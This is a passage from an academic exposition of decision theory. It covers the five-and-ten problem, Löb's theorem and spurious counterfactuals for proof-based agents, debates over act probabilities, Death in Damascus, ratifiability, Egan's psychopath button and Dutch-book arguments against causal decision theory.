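where x runs over the possible payoffs. Each probability above the line is zero and so is the one below it, so the value is undefined and EDT can't compare the five with the ten.

Telling the agent to ignore acts with undefined values wouldn't help, because it would then take whichever amount it was certain it would take, even if that was the five.

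Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that this kind of self-knowledge is hard to avoid for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it models. Standard Bayesian models give probability 1 to every logical truth, and it is a logical truth that a given deterministic program has a given output. So a Bayesian agent that knows its own program also knows what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem exposes a gap in our understanding of how any agent works out the consequences of acts it won't perform. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will really have trouble choosing between two banknotes.

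### A proof that makes itself true

An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities never divides by zero, but it can fail in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs that can refer to each other's source code. The universe program, U, returns whatever amount the agent takes. The agent program, A, spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. It takes the five if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the ten.

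We would expect it to find only the sentence with x = 5 and y = 10, and so to take the ten. In fact it takes the five if the search is long enough. Let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

The arrow is the "if" of formal logic. A sentence with this arrow is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it is true whenever its first part is false.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P within the search limit. The agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes the five.
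2. The universe program then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent has not taken the ten, so "A = 10" is false, which makes the second half of P true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can carry it out too.

At this point there seem to be two consistent possibilities. Either P has a proof and the agent takes the five, or it has none and the agent takes the ten. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, eliminates the second. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", this is

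□(□P → P) → □P

Step 4 satisfies the theorem's condition, so P is provable. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the five.

The proof of Löb's theorem depends on three conditions that *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of logic course notes, traces to a 1939 textbook by Hilbert and Bernays. First, if the system proves a sentence, it proves that the sentence is provable. Second, it proves that if "if A, then B" and A are both provable, then B is provable. Third, it proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that the sentence is provable. The proof constructs a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, where □ means "it is provable that". Given this equivalence, the second condition yields □L → (□□L → □P), and the third yields □L → □□L, so the system proves □L → □P. By assumption it also proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P. This is equivalent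 to L, so the system proves L. By the first condition it then proves □L, and P follows.

Every sentence the agent proves is true. Its mistake is to treat "A = 10 → U = 0" as information about what it would get by taking the ten, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take it. The system can also prove "A = 10 → U = 10" by reading the universe program. The two sentences don't contradict each other, since together they imply only that A is not 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem "spurious counterfactuals". Further thought doesn't correct the agent's mistake, and neither does experience, because the agent takes the five and never observes what the ten would have paid.

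Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for systems with limited resources. There the same kind of reasoning is helpful, because it lets programs that can write proofs about each other cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

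Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged their example slightly, because taking the five is the agent's response to finding a proof, while taking the ten is only its default. They also consider a more even-handed agent, which searches for proofs about what its acts lead to, shortest first, and takes whichever act is better according to the first proof it finds. In the simple universe it takes the ten, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But we could replace the universe program with one that behaves identically but is much harder to analyse. The non-spurious proof then gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

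### The case against predicting one's own choice

Some philosophers would say that the agent went wrong as soon as it predicted its choice. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no probabilities for the acts they are choosing among. Isaac Levi defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Itzhak Gilboa defended a version of it in 1994.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses. On the weak thesis, someone making a choice doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis would be enough to prevent the division by zero. The strong one conflicts with Jeffrey's original theory, which gives every act a probability.

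One argument for the strong thesis starts from bets. A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is by her betting rate, the ratio of price to prize at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Spohn points out that this measure fails for her own acts. Suppose someone choosing between the two bills can pay $12 for a bet that returns $18 if she takes the five. If she bets and takes the five, she ends up with $11, which is better than the ten. If the price is $6 and the prize is $9, the ratio is still two-thirds, but betting and taking the five would leave her with only $8, so she refuses. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain and not on the ratio, so she has no betting rate for taking the five.

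Rabinowicz replies that she will buy the larger bet only if she is confident that she would then take the five. If her confidence comes from being certain that she'll choose rationally, the argument for the strong thesis conflicts with the weak thesis. He accepts a revised argument, on which offering her such a bet changes how likely she is to take the five, so the offer can't measure a probability she already had. But he concludes only that betting rates are a poor measure in such cases. Probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and she may have beliefs that nobody can measure by offering her bets.

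Levi's own argument starts with a bet that pays $1 if the agent takes the ten. She should be willing to pay any price up to $1, because she can buy the bet, take the ten and lose nothing. Her betting rate for taking the ten is therefore 1. If that is also her probability, she is certain that she won't take the five. But on Levi's view, someone who is certain that she won't do something no longer has it as an option. The ten is then her only option, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi explains that he rejects act probabilities, though he doesn't consider them incoherent, because he wants principles of choice to distinguish, at least sometimes, between available acts and rational ones.

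Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow car may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will also swerve. Levi answers that such doubts can't arise in his example, because buying the bet and taking the ten is a single option, and an agent must believe that she will carry out whatever option she chooses.

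Levi seems right about his example, so the weak point is his claim about freedom. Someone may be certain that she won't take the five precisely because she has compared the two bills. She can still reach for the five, and only her preference for more money keeps her from doing so.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, offers a better version of the argument from free choice. She describes someone who has kept 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions and is thinking about training for a marathon. Someone else will train reliably but has only a 30 percent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first person would be wrong to treat her chance of giving up like a lottery, because whether she gives up is up to her. Vavova doesn't conclude that this person can't assign a probability to finishing, and thinks the figure may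 help her plan, for instance by finding people to support her. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also argues that the worry about agency does not rule out every use of self-prediction in deliberation.

Spohn argues more simply that act probabilities play no part in choosing, because people pick the act they like most, "be its probability as it may". Rabinowicz answers that probabilities can have no role in choosing without being harmful, and that someone who has evidence about her choice does not lose it when she starts to deliberate. Act probabilities can also be useful, because an agent may reasonably spend less time on an unattractive option if she is unlikely to choose it, and changes in her act probabilities explain why some deliberation never settles.

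James Joyce and Alan Hájek also defend act probabilities. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) objects that the strong thesis would leave gaps in an agent's beliefs. If this morning she had a probability for taking the five, she would lose it when she started deliberating and regain it when she finished, though no new evidence called for either change. The gap would also spread to other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. It would also be odd if onlookers could predict an agent's act but she, who knows her own mind best, could not.

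Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are ordinary. Their detective, Miss Marple, was 75 percent confident at breakfast that the butler did it. She learned something important at lunch and is still thinking it through. Reporting her confidence as 75 percent would now be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. If deliberation is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do, the missing act probabilities are no more mysterious. They concede that we could also say Marple retains the old figure until she has finished, and that the dispute is then partly about what to call a probability.

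Even if deliberators can have probabilities for their own acts, it doesn't follow that those acts are always predictable. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes the weaker thesis that when an agent is free to choose, her act can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she doesn't decide at random. Demski and Garrabrant describe such a case, in which an agent resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells her she will do, so no predictor can tell her a correct forecast.

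A more practical complaint against EDT is that it requires a joint distribution over acts and outcomes, when it should be enough to know what an act would bring about. Many of the acts people consider are new, so there is no obvious distribution to use. The complaint is fair, but it often makes no difference to the choice. If the agent knows that a new act would yield exactly $10, the act's evidential value is 10 whatever positive probability she gives to performing it. The joint distribution matters when the payoff depends on an uncertain state, because she then needs to know how likely that state is given that she performs the new act.

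### What Savage's table leaves out

In Savage's form, which requires no act probabilities, the five-and-ten problem becomes a table with a single column, in which X_5 is 5 and X_10 is 10, and the agent takes the ten. Levi thinks Savage was right to treat acts and states differently. He reads them as roles that propositions play within a given decision problem, with only propositions in the role of states receiving unconditional probabilities. For example, "She takes the ten" is an act in the agent's own problem but a state in the problem of a bystander betting on her.

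The difficulty is that a complete state in Savage's sense includes the agent's brain or program, and therefore what the agent does. Once the states settle the act, the table has two columns.

| | State in which the agent takes the five | State in which the agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| X_5 | 5 | ? |
| X_10 | ? | 10 |

Consistency determines the entries for the acts that the agent actually does and leaves the others open. The obvious way to fill them in is with 5 and 10, but nothing that ever happens would contradict a different choice. For any act with a probability strictly between zero and one,

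E[X_a] = P(A = a) · E[X_a | A = a] + P(A ≠ a) · E[X_a | A ≠ a]

As the probability of the act falls to zero, so does the weight of the first term, and the value of the act comes entirely from states in which the agent does something else. Suppose the agent is certain to take the five and we replace the lower question mark with 0. Then E[X_5] is 5 and E[X_10] is 0, so Savage's rule recommends the five, just as the spurious proof did. The agent takes it and receives 5, as the table implies, so it never gets a payoff that exposes the mistake in the table.

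When a person takes the five, the missing entry describes something that could have happened, since she could have taken the other bill and had $10. A deterministic program's missing entries describe something impossible, as the unchosen outputs did under FDT, so there is no possible event whose payoff we could look up. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to construct the hypothetical world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't do. They think answering this requires a theory of counterfactual reasoning that nobody yet has.

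We can avoid the impossibility by going back to a small world whose states leave out the program. This is harmless in the five-and-ten problem because the program affects the money only through the act, so the table with a single column is correct. In Newcomb's problem the program also affects what the predictor puts in the box, so the states "box full" and "box empty" are still evidence about the act.

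This creates a problem for anyone who wants to leave out act probabilities altogether. Suppose an agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, and her overall probability that it is full is 0.3. Then

P(A = one) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

Someone who refuses to give her acts probabilities must therefore refuse to give one to the contents of the box, as Rabinowicz notes about the strong thesis in general. The dominance argument for two-boxing still works without that probability, but other causal calculations don't. The driver facing the extortionist needs a probability that his threat is real, and if her refusal is evidence about the threat, that probability can likewise imply a probability that she will refuse. Levi accepts this consequence, holding that such cases aren't proper decision problems and that his thesis counts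 against both Jeffrey's theory and CDT insofar as the two conflict.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why small worlds look natural to us. We describe a decision problem from outside it, so we can imagine putting different agents into the same situation. In doing so, we have already divided the world into an agent and the rest of the world, which has a hole where the agent goes. An agent inside the world doesn't observe this division, and Savage's form offers no way to find it.

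### Giving every act a small chance

Requiring every act to have positive probability ensures that every conditional expectation exists, but the expectations can still be badly wrong. An agent that knows its own program could meet this requirement by giving a small probability ε to each act it doesn't intend, since no real machine is perfectly reliable. The formal theories in later sections rely on a requirement of this kind.

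Suppose an agent always takes the five unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, which happens with probability ε. A damaged agent takes the ten and then does other things that cost it $20.

| Act | Expected value of the row | Conditional expectation | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the five | 5 − 20ε | 5 | 20ε |
| Take the ten | 10 − 20ε | −10 | −20 + 20ε |

Taking the ten has an evidential value of −10, however small ε is, because it is conclusive evidence of damage. An EDT agent therefore takes the five, and its belief that only a damaged agent would take the ten remains true because it acts on that belief. Soares and Fallenstein use a similar example to argue that undefined probabilities aren't the underlying problem. The conditional distribution may be well defined and still reflect whatever would actually cause the agent to take an unusual act.

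CDT gives the right answer here. Intervening on the act leaves the probability of damage at ε, so taking the ten is better by 5. But to calculate this, the agent needs a causal graph in which its act is a single node. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a machine would contain transistors but no such node, and that it isn't obvious how to draw a node around the right parts.

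Adding uncertainty does little to help agents that act on proofs either. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that is 95 percent sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can often reproduce the spurious proof on the assumption that it is in one.

The agent could instead choose at random among all its acts from time to time, a strategy known as epsilon-exploration. This is better than waiting for cosmic rays, because a deliberate random choice is no sign of damage. Over enough similar problems, the agent will take the ten often enough to learn that doing so pays 10. The method works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it can tell, it could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure of what it will do should do something else.

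An agent that explores can still learn the wrong lesson when others react to what it is like. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that results from a rare random choice, or may not think it worth punishing, so the explorer learns that stealing is worthwhile. But if it began stealing regularly, the interviewer would see this and wouldn't hire it.

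### Conditional probabilities without the ratio

The division by zero comes from defining P(B | A) as P(A and B) / P(A). We could instead take conditional probabilities as basic and require them to equal this ratio only when P(A) is positive. Rabinowicz suggests this as a way to reconcile evidential decision theory with the strong thesis. An agent can be certain of having $5 given that she takes the five, without assigning any probability to taking it. He requires only that her probabilities, which may have gaps, could be extended to a complete and consistent set.

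She must be careful about which conditional probabilities she has, since some combinations bring act probabilities back. For example, suppose she thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. Suppose she also thinks she will take one box with probability 0.9 if it is full and 0.1 if it is empty. Then

P(one) = 0.1 + 0.8 · P(full)

P(full) = 0.1 + 0.8 · P(one)

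The only solution gives both a probability of 0.5. EDT needs only the first pair of conditional probabilities, so the agent can avoid this by having no opinion about the second. Levi argues that Newcomb's problem supplies the second pair, and that the first can't be derived from it without unconditional probabilities for the predictions. His objection doesn't apply if the problem directly states how often the predictor is right about each kind of chooser.

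Taking conditional probabilities as basic lets us define the evidential value of an unchosen act, but doesn't guarantee that the value is correct. An agent that is certain to take the five can set E[X | A = 10] to 10 or to 0. The rules of probability permit either value because the condition has probability zero, so the ratio formula doesn't constrain it. For a program that knows its own code, the condition is a contradiction. Theories of basic conditional probability usually either leave such cases undefined or give every proposition probability 1 in them, so that the agent would be certain of receiving $10 and also certain of receiving nothing.

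### Limits on proofs about oneself

The remaining remedies change what a proof-based agent may prove about itself, or how it uses the proofs. One option, raised in the forum discussion *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, is to keep the agent's source code out of the axioms. The system then can't prove that the agent would take the five if it found a proof of P, so it can't reach step 4 and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. A commenter objects that this restores a barrier between the decision process and everything else. The barrier is harmless when the program affects the world only through its act, but it is harder to maintain when a predictor has a copy of the program, because a full description of the world then includes the code.

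Another forum post, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, proposes comparing modified copies of the agent. Each copy is identical to the original from its creation, except that it immediately takes one fixed act when it reaches the decision. The agent looks for a proof that one of the copies has the highest expected utility, and does what that copy does. The copy that takes the ten actually gets $10, so nothing in the comparison is impossible. This resembles an intervention on the program, and it raises a question that is also open in FDT, which is whether to modify other programs that closely resemble the agent's.

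Demski and Garrabrant's rule about being too sure can also be adapted to proofs. The agent first searches for a proof that it won't take a particular bill, and takes that bill if it finds such a proof. If the proof system proves only truths, the search can't succeed, because the agent would then make the proof's conclusion false. This also blocks the spurious proof. The system can prove "A = 10 → U = 10" from the universe program, so if it could also prove "A = 10 → U = 0", it could combine the two into a proof that the agent won't take the ten. Provided that the first search is long enough to cover such combinations, the agent takes the ten and never has to act on the rule. When the rule uses probabilities instead of proofs, the agent sometimes has to take the five to remain unsure of what it will do.

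The commenter who objected to the barrier prefers a different rule. For each act a, the agent finds the highest u for which it can prove "if A = a, then U is at least u", and it takes the act with the highest such bound. This works in the five-and-ten problem. The system can prove from the universe program that U is at least 10 if the agent takes the ten, so the highest bound is at least 10. The agent performs the act with that bound, so if the system proves only truths, the payoff is at least 10, and the agent must have taken the ten. The rule needs no restriction on self-knowledge, because it relies on a proof only about the act that the agent goes on to perform. But it ranks acts by what they guarantee, so if U is the amount actually paid, the agent would take $10 for certain over a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing.

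## When choosing changes the best choice: Death in Damascus

An agent who is certain of her choice may be unable to value the alternatives. An undecided agent can face a different problem, in which every change in what she expects to do changes which act looks best. Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. In the version in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a man meets Death at a market in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides all night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

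To turn this into a decision problem, suppose Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and will wait for him there. The man can't influence the prediction, and he knows it is never wrong. Surviving is worth 10 to him, and travelling to Aleppo reduces his payoff by 1.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Let q be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. Because the prediction is perfect, q is also his probability that Death will be there. The causal values are

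E[X | do(Aleppo)] = −1 · q + 9 · (1 − q) = 9 − 10q

E[X | do(Damascus)] = 10 · q + 0 · (1 − q) = 10q

If the man is sure that he will go, CDT values Aleppo at −1 and Damascus at 10. If he is sure that he will stay, it values Aleppo at 9 and Damascus at 0. The more likely he thinks he is to choose one city, the better the other looks. The two values are equal only when q, his probability of going, is 0.45, and each is then 4.5. EDT's values don't depend on q. Conditioning on the act gives −1 for Aleppo and 0 for Damascus, so an evidential agent expects to die either way and stays in Damascus to avoid the journey. FDT gives the same two numbers, because Death's prediction changes with the output of the man's decision function.

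The act-indexed payoffs, which are the rows of the table, stay fixed. Only the probabilities of the columns change, because they depend on how likely the man thinks he is to make each choice. The probabilities in Newcomb's problem also depend on the agent's view of his own choice, but this doesn't affect the recommendation, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at every probability. In Death in Damascus, the causal advantage of Aleppo is 9 − 20q, which changes sign as q increases, so Savage's formula gives no answer until we specify how likely the man thinks he is to go there.

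The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for both plans to be unstable. Suppose Death is right with probability r about both people who go and people who stay. A man who is sure that he will stay then values Aleppo at 10r − 1 and Damascus at 10 − 10r. Aleppo looks better to him when r is above 0.55, and at any such accuracy neither plan is stable. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) gives a case with the same structure, in which a game-show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he predicts you won't open, and box A pays an extra $10 whatever it contains. Plommer asks which piece of CDT's shifting advice is correct in such cases, if any is, and, separately, how an agent who keeps following the advice could ever stop changing her mind.

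### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for whether a choice survives being made. The agent supposes that she has settled on a, revises her probabilities for the states accordingly, and uses them to value every act. Her choice is ratifiable if a still comes out best. In symbols, a is ratifiable if, for every available act b,

E[X_a | A = a] ≥ E[X_b | A = a]

Both sides have the same condition. EDT instead compares E[X_a | A = a] with E[X_b | A = b], so it uses different probabilities for the two acts.

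In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, an agent who supposes that she has settled on one box values one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 901,000. If she supposes that she has settled on both, the values are 100,000 and 101,000, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey hoped that the ratifiability test would make EDT agree with CDT, but he later conceded that it doesn't always do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce argued that the reasons for requiring ratifiability are themselves causal, so a theory that requires it is no longer purely evidential.

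Jeffrey's definition concerns the decision to do a, which can differ from doing it. In the encyclopedia's example, a driver considers taking a flooded road. Driving through would be quickest, but deciding to do so may end with a swamped car. Paul Weirich and William Harper therefore applied the test to the options themselves and valued them causally.

Neither option is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. If the man supposes that he has settled on Aleppo, he would rather stay, because staying is worth 10 and going is worth −1. If he supposes that he has settled on Damascus, he would rather go, because going is worth 9 and staying is worth 0. He has a ratifiable option if he can choose at random and Death can't foresee the result. For example, he might use a device that sends him to Aleppo with probability 0.45, while Death, who knows only those odds, picks a city independently with the same odds.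 Both cities are then worth 4.5 to the man, so he has no reason to overrule the device.

### A few steps of deliberation

Skyrms's model of deliberation, applied earlier to the smoking problem with evidential values, can also use causal values. In a simple version for Death in Damascus, the man starts out 90 percent sure that he will go to Aleppo, and at each step he changes q by 0.02 times Aleppo's current advantage.

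| Step | q | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 2.88 | 6.12 |
| 3 | 0.547 | 3.53 | 5.47 |
| 4 | 0.508 | 3.92 | 5.08 |

Each step removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to 0.45, whether he starts above or below it. So 0.45 is an equilibrium, where neither act has an advantage and he stops revising. But he reaches it only if he revises in small enough steps. If he multiplies the advantage by 0.1 instead of 0.02, each step replaces q with 0.9 − q, so if he starts at 0.8, he moves to 0.1, back to 0.8, and so on forever.

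Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, treats this instability as a problem for CDT and develops a "deliberational decision theory" to solve it. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, denies that CDT needs to be changed. He holds that an agent should consider all the available information about what her acts would cause, including her own inclinations, before she makes a binding choice. On this view, a man who is 90 percent sure of going to Aleppo and stays in Damascus because staying is worth 9 has stopped deliberating too early.

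Both accounts can end with a probability for each act instead of a decision. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

### Ending undecided

At q = 0.45 the cities tie, so CDT permits either, and some impulse or habit has to break the tie. If the man sets out for Aleppo, he then knows Death is there and wishes he had stayed. Arntzenius thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions, a rule he names after the singer Edith Piaf. Joyce agrees that the regret is foreseeable but doesn't count it against the choice.

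Arntzenius's solution is a mixed decision, in which the agent chooses the probabilities of the acts and so has nothing to regret. Plommer objects that Arntzenius miscalculates the value of such a decision. Plommer compares it to a bet about two animals, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. An even $100 bet on Tim's species is fair whichever side you take. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose. Averaging the values of the two bets, each fair on its own, is a mistake because the side you take is correlated with the result.

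In Damascus, averaging gives the mixed decision a value of 4.5, which is correct if Death foresees only the odds. If he foresees the city in which the man ends up, the man always dies and pays for the journey 45 percent of the time, so the decision is worth −0.45. Each city still has a causal value of 4.5, because the man still assigns a 0.45 probability to Death being in Aleppo. Plommer concludes that mixed decisions do not solve many of these problems, and he tentatively accepts Joyce's account instead.

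How much this matters depends on what indecision is. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, describes a view, which he thinks Arntzenius may favour, on which being undecided just means being uncertain about what one will do. On that view, −0.45 is a forecast rather than the value of a third option. If the man can choose to remain undecided, doing so is worse than going straight to either city, and 0.45 is no longer an equilibrium.

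There can also be more than one equilibrium. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who may take one of three boxes, which a reliable predictor has filled as follows.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

An agent who thinks the predictions equally likely finds red best. As she leans towards red, green looks better, and as she leans towards green, the transparent box looks better. If she becomes certain that she will take the transparent box, all three boxes are worth £100, so she has no reason to change her mind and is in equilibrium. She is also in equilibrium if she gives probability 2/3 to taking red and 1/3 to taking green, which makes each of those boxes worth £110. Schwarz asks whether every equilibrium is rationally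 acceptable, only those the agent could reach by deliberating, or only the best by some measure. He prefers the last answer, which seems to favour the second equilibrium.

Suppose a merchant in Damascus charges 1 to toss a fair coin that Death can't foresee, with heads for Aleppo and tails for Damascus. The toss is worth half of 9 − 10q plus half of 10q, which is 4.5 whatever q is, or 3.5 after the fee. At least one of the cities always has a causal value of 4.5 or more, so CDT never recommends paying. Yet people who buy the toss average 3.5, while people who choose for themselves always die. Ahmed used a purchase of this kind as an objection to CDT in 2014. A causal theorist can answer that, given where Death already is, one of the cities would be better than the toss. But the man doesn't know which one, and Death is always in the city he picks.

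### The psychopath button

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT gives plainly wrong advice in some of these problems. In his best-known case, which *Egan and Agents* quotes, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live with them than die. He is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan concludes that pressing it is irrational.

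Suppose leaving the button alone is worth 0, pressing it is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath, and pressing it is worth −90 if he is. The probability that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he refrains. Pressing has a causal value of 10 − 100s, where s is his current probability of being a psychopath. While he doesn't expect to press, s is about 0.05, so pressing is worth about 5 and CDT recommends it. EDT uses the probability given that he presses, 0.9, and values pressing at −80.

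Joyce replies that Egan stops the calculation too soon. As Paul becomes more inclined to press, s rises, and pressing loses its advantage when s reaches 0.1. This happens when he thinks the probability that he will press is 1/17, or about 6 percent. CDT therefore doesn't require Paul to press based on his initial beliefs about himself. At the equilibrium, though, both acts are worth 0, so CDT permits either, whereas Egan's objection was that pressing is irrational. Requiring ratifiability would rule out pressing, but with these numbers it would also rule out refraining, because if Paul were sure he would refrain, pressing would be worth 5.

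Evidential theorists can accept EDT's verdict here, but the reasoning behind it also seems to forbid smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Many people share Egan's view of the button but would smoke. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT meant to satisfy both intuitions. The agent picks out a fact that her act is evidence about but doesn't influence, such as whether she has the lesion, and asks how EDT would perform if that fact were already settled one way or the other. If the comparison of her acts would then rely on misleading evidence, she assigns the fact the same probability conditional on each act. In the smoking problem any shared value will do, because smoking is better by 10 at every level of risk. In the button case the value matters, because a shared probability below 0.1 favours pressing. The proposal can therefore reach Egan's verdict only by leaving Paul's probabilities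 unequal or by using a shared value above 0.1.

Dorothy Edgington sought the same pair of verdicts from the causal side. Her theory weights an outcome by the probability that the act will causally contribute to it, given that the agent does the act. Mohajeri (2023) argues in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory* that the theory can't give both verdicts. He values a long life at 10, a short one at 0 and the joy of smoking at 1. The probability of cancer is 0.6 for smokers and 0.2 for people who quit. Smoking doesn't cause the short life, but it does cause the joy, so it contributes to the outcome "short life with the joy of smoking". That outcome gets its full conditional probability of 0.6. Smoking is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, as under EDT. Edgington reached the opposite result by asking only whether smoking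 causes the short life. Mohajeri replies that this doesn't follow her general rule, and that the answer changes if one asks about a different part of the outcome.

Ahmed defends EDT but doesn't rely on Egan's cases. He argues that if we analysed some other problems the way Egan analyses these cases, every option would count as irrational.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Egan's objection appeals to intuition, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues from financial losses. In its "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The box he buys therefore contains money with probability 0.25, and he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

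CDT nevertheless favours buying. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then

P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The two boxes' probabilities of containing $3 sum to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. Its causal value is at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, which is better than declining. An EDT agent values each box at −$0.25 and declines. The envelope problem of Spencer and Wells has a similar structure, but there the causal agent only misses a gain, while here she pays $1 for a box.

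Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will use CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday he evaluates that purchase as he would any other future event, and its expected value is −$0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. This is a Dutch book, a series of choices that each seem acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. An agent who used EDT on Monday and expected to use CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is Tuesday's choice.

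The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens a reply causal theorists might make, that a rational buyer is unpredictable. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she profits by replacing the $3 with an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost. A seller could also predict a deterministic program perfectly by reading its source code. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer, but CDT never ranks tossing a coin above both boxes. If the seller can see him toss and then empties the boxes, CDT advises against tossing.

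In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that this is an argument against a version of CDT that uses the agent's probabilities from before she deliberates. He thinks that to be rational, a choice must be best by the agent's probabilities at the moment she makes it. A buyer who has settled on box 1 expects the money to be in box 2, so he can't rationally choose box 1, and the same goes for box 2 and for declining. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

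If she can foresee it, there is no equilibrium. Schwarz thinks that declining is then intuitively better than buying, though he could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle the choice. An agent who knows that he will foolishly buy a box might as well pay the $0.20. On this reply, CDT doesn't recommend buying a box, but it doesn't recommend declining either, because the lower bound of $0.50 holds whatever probabilities the buyer ends up with.

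Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss two repairs that would keep two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The first is for the buyer to carry out on Tuesday the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then avoid the certain loss, but he would still lose money on average in the single sale. The second is for him to use several probability distributions at once and judge each act by the distribution on which it does worst. For each box, there is a distribution on which it is probably empty, so he declines both. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing dominates there.

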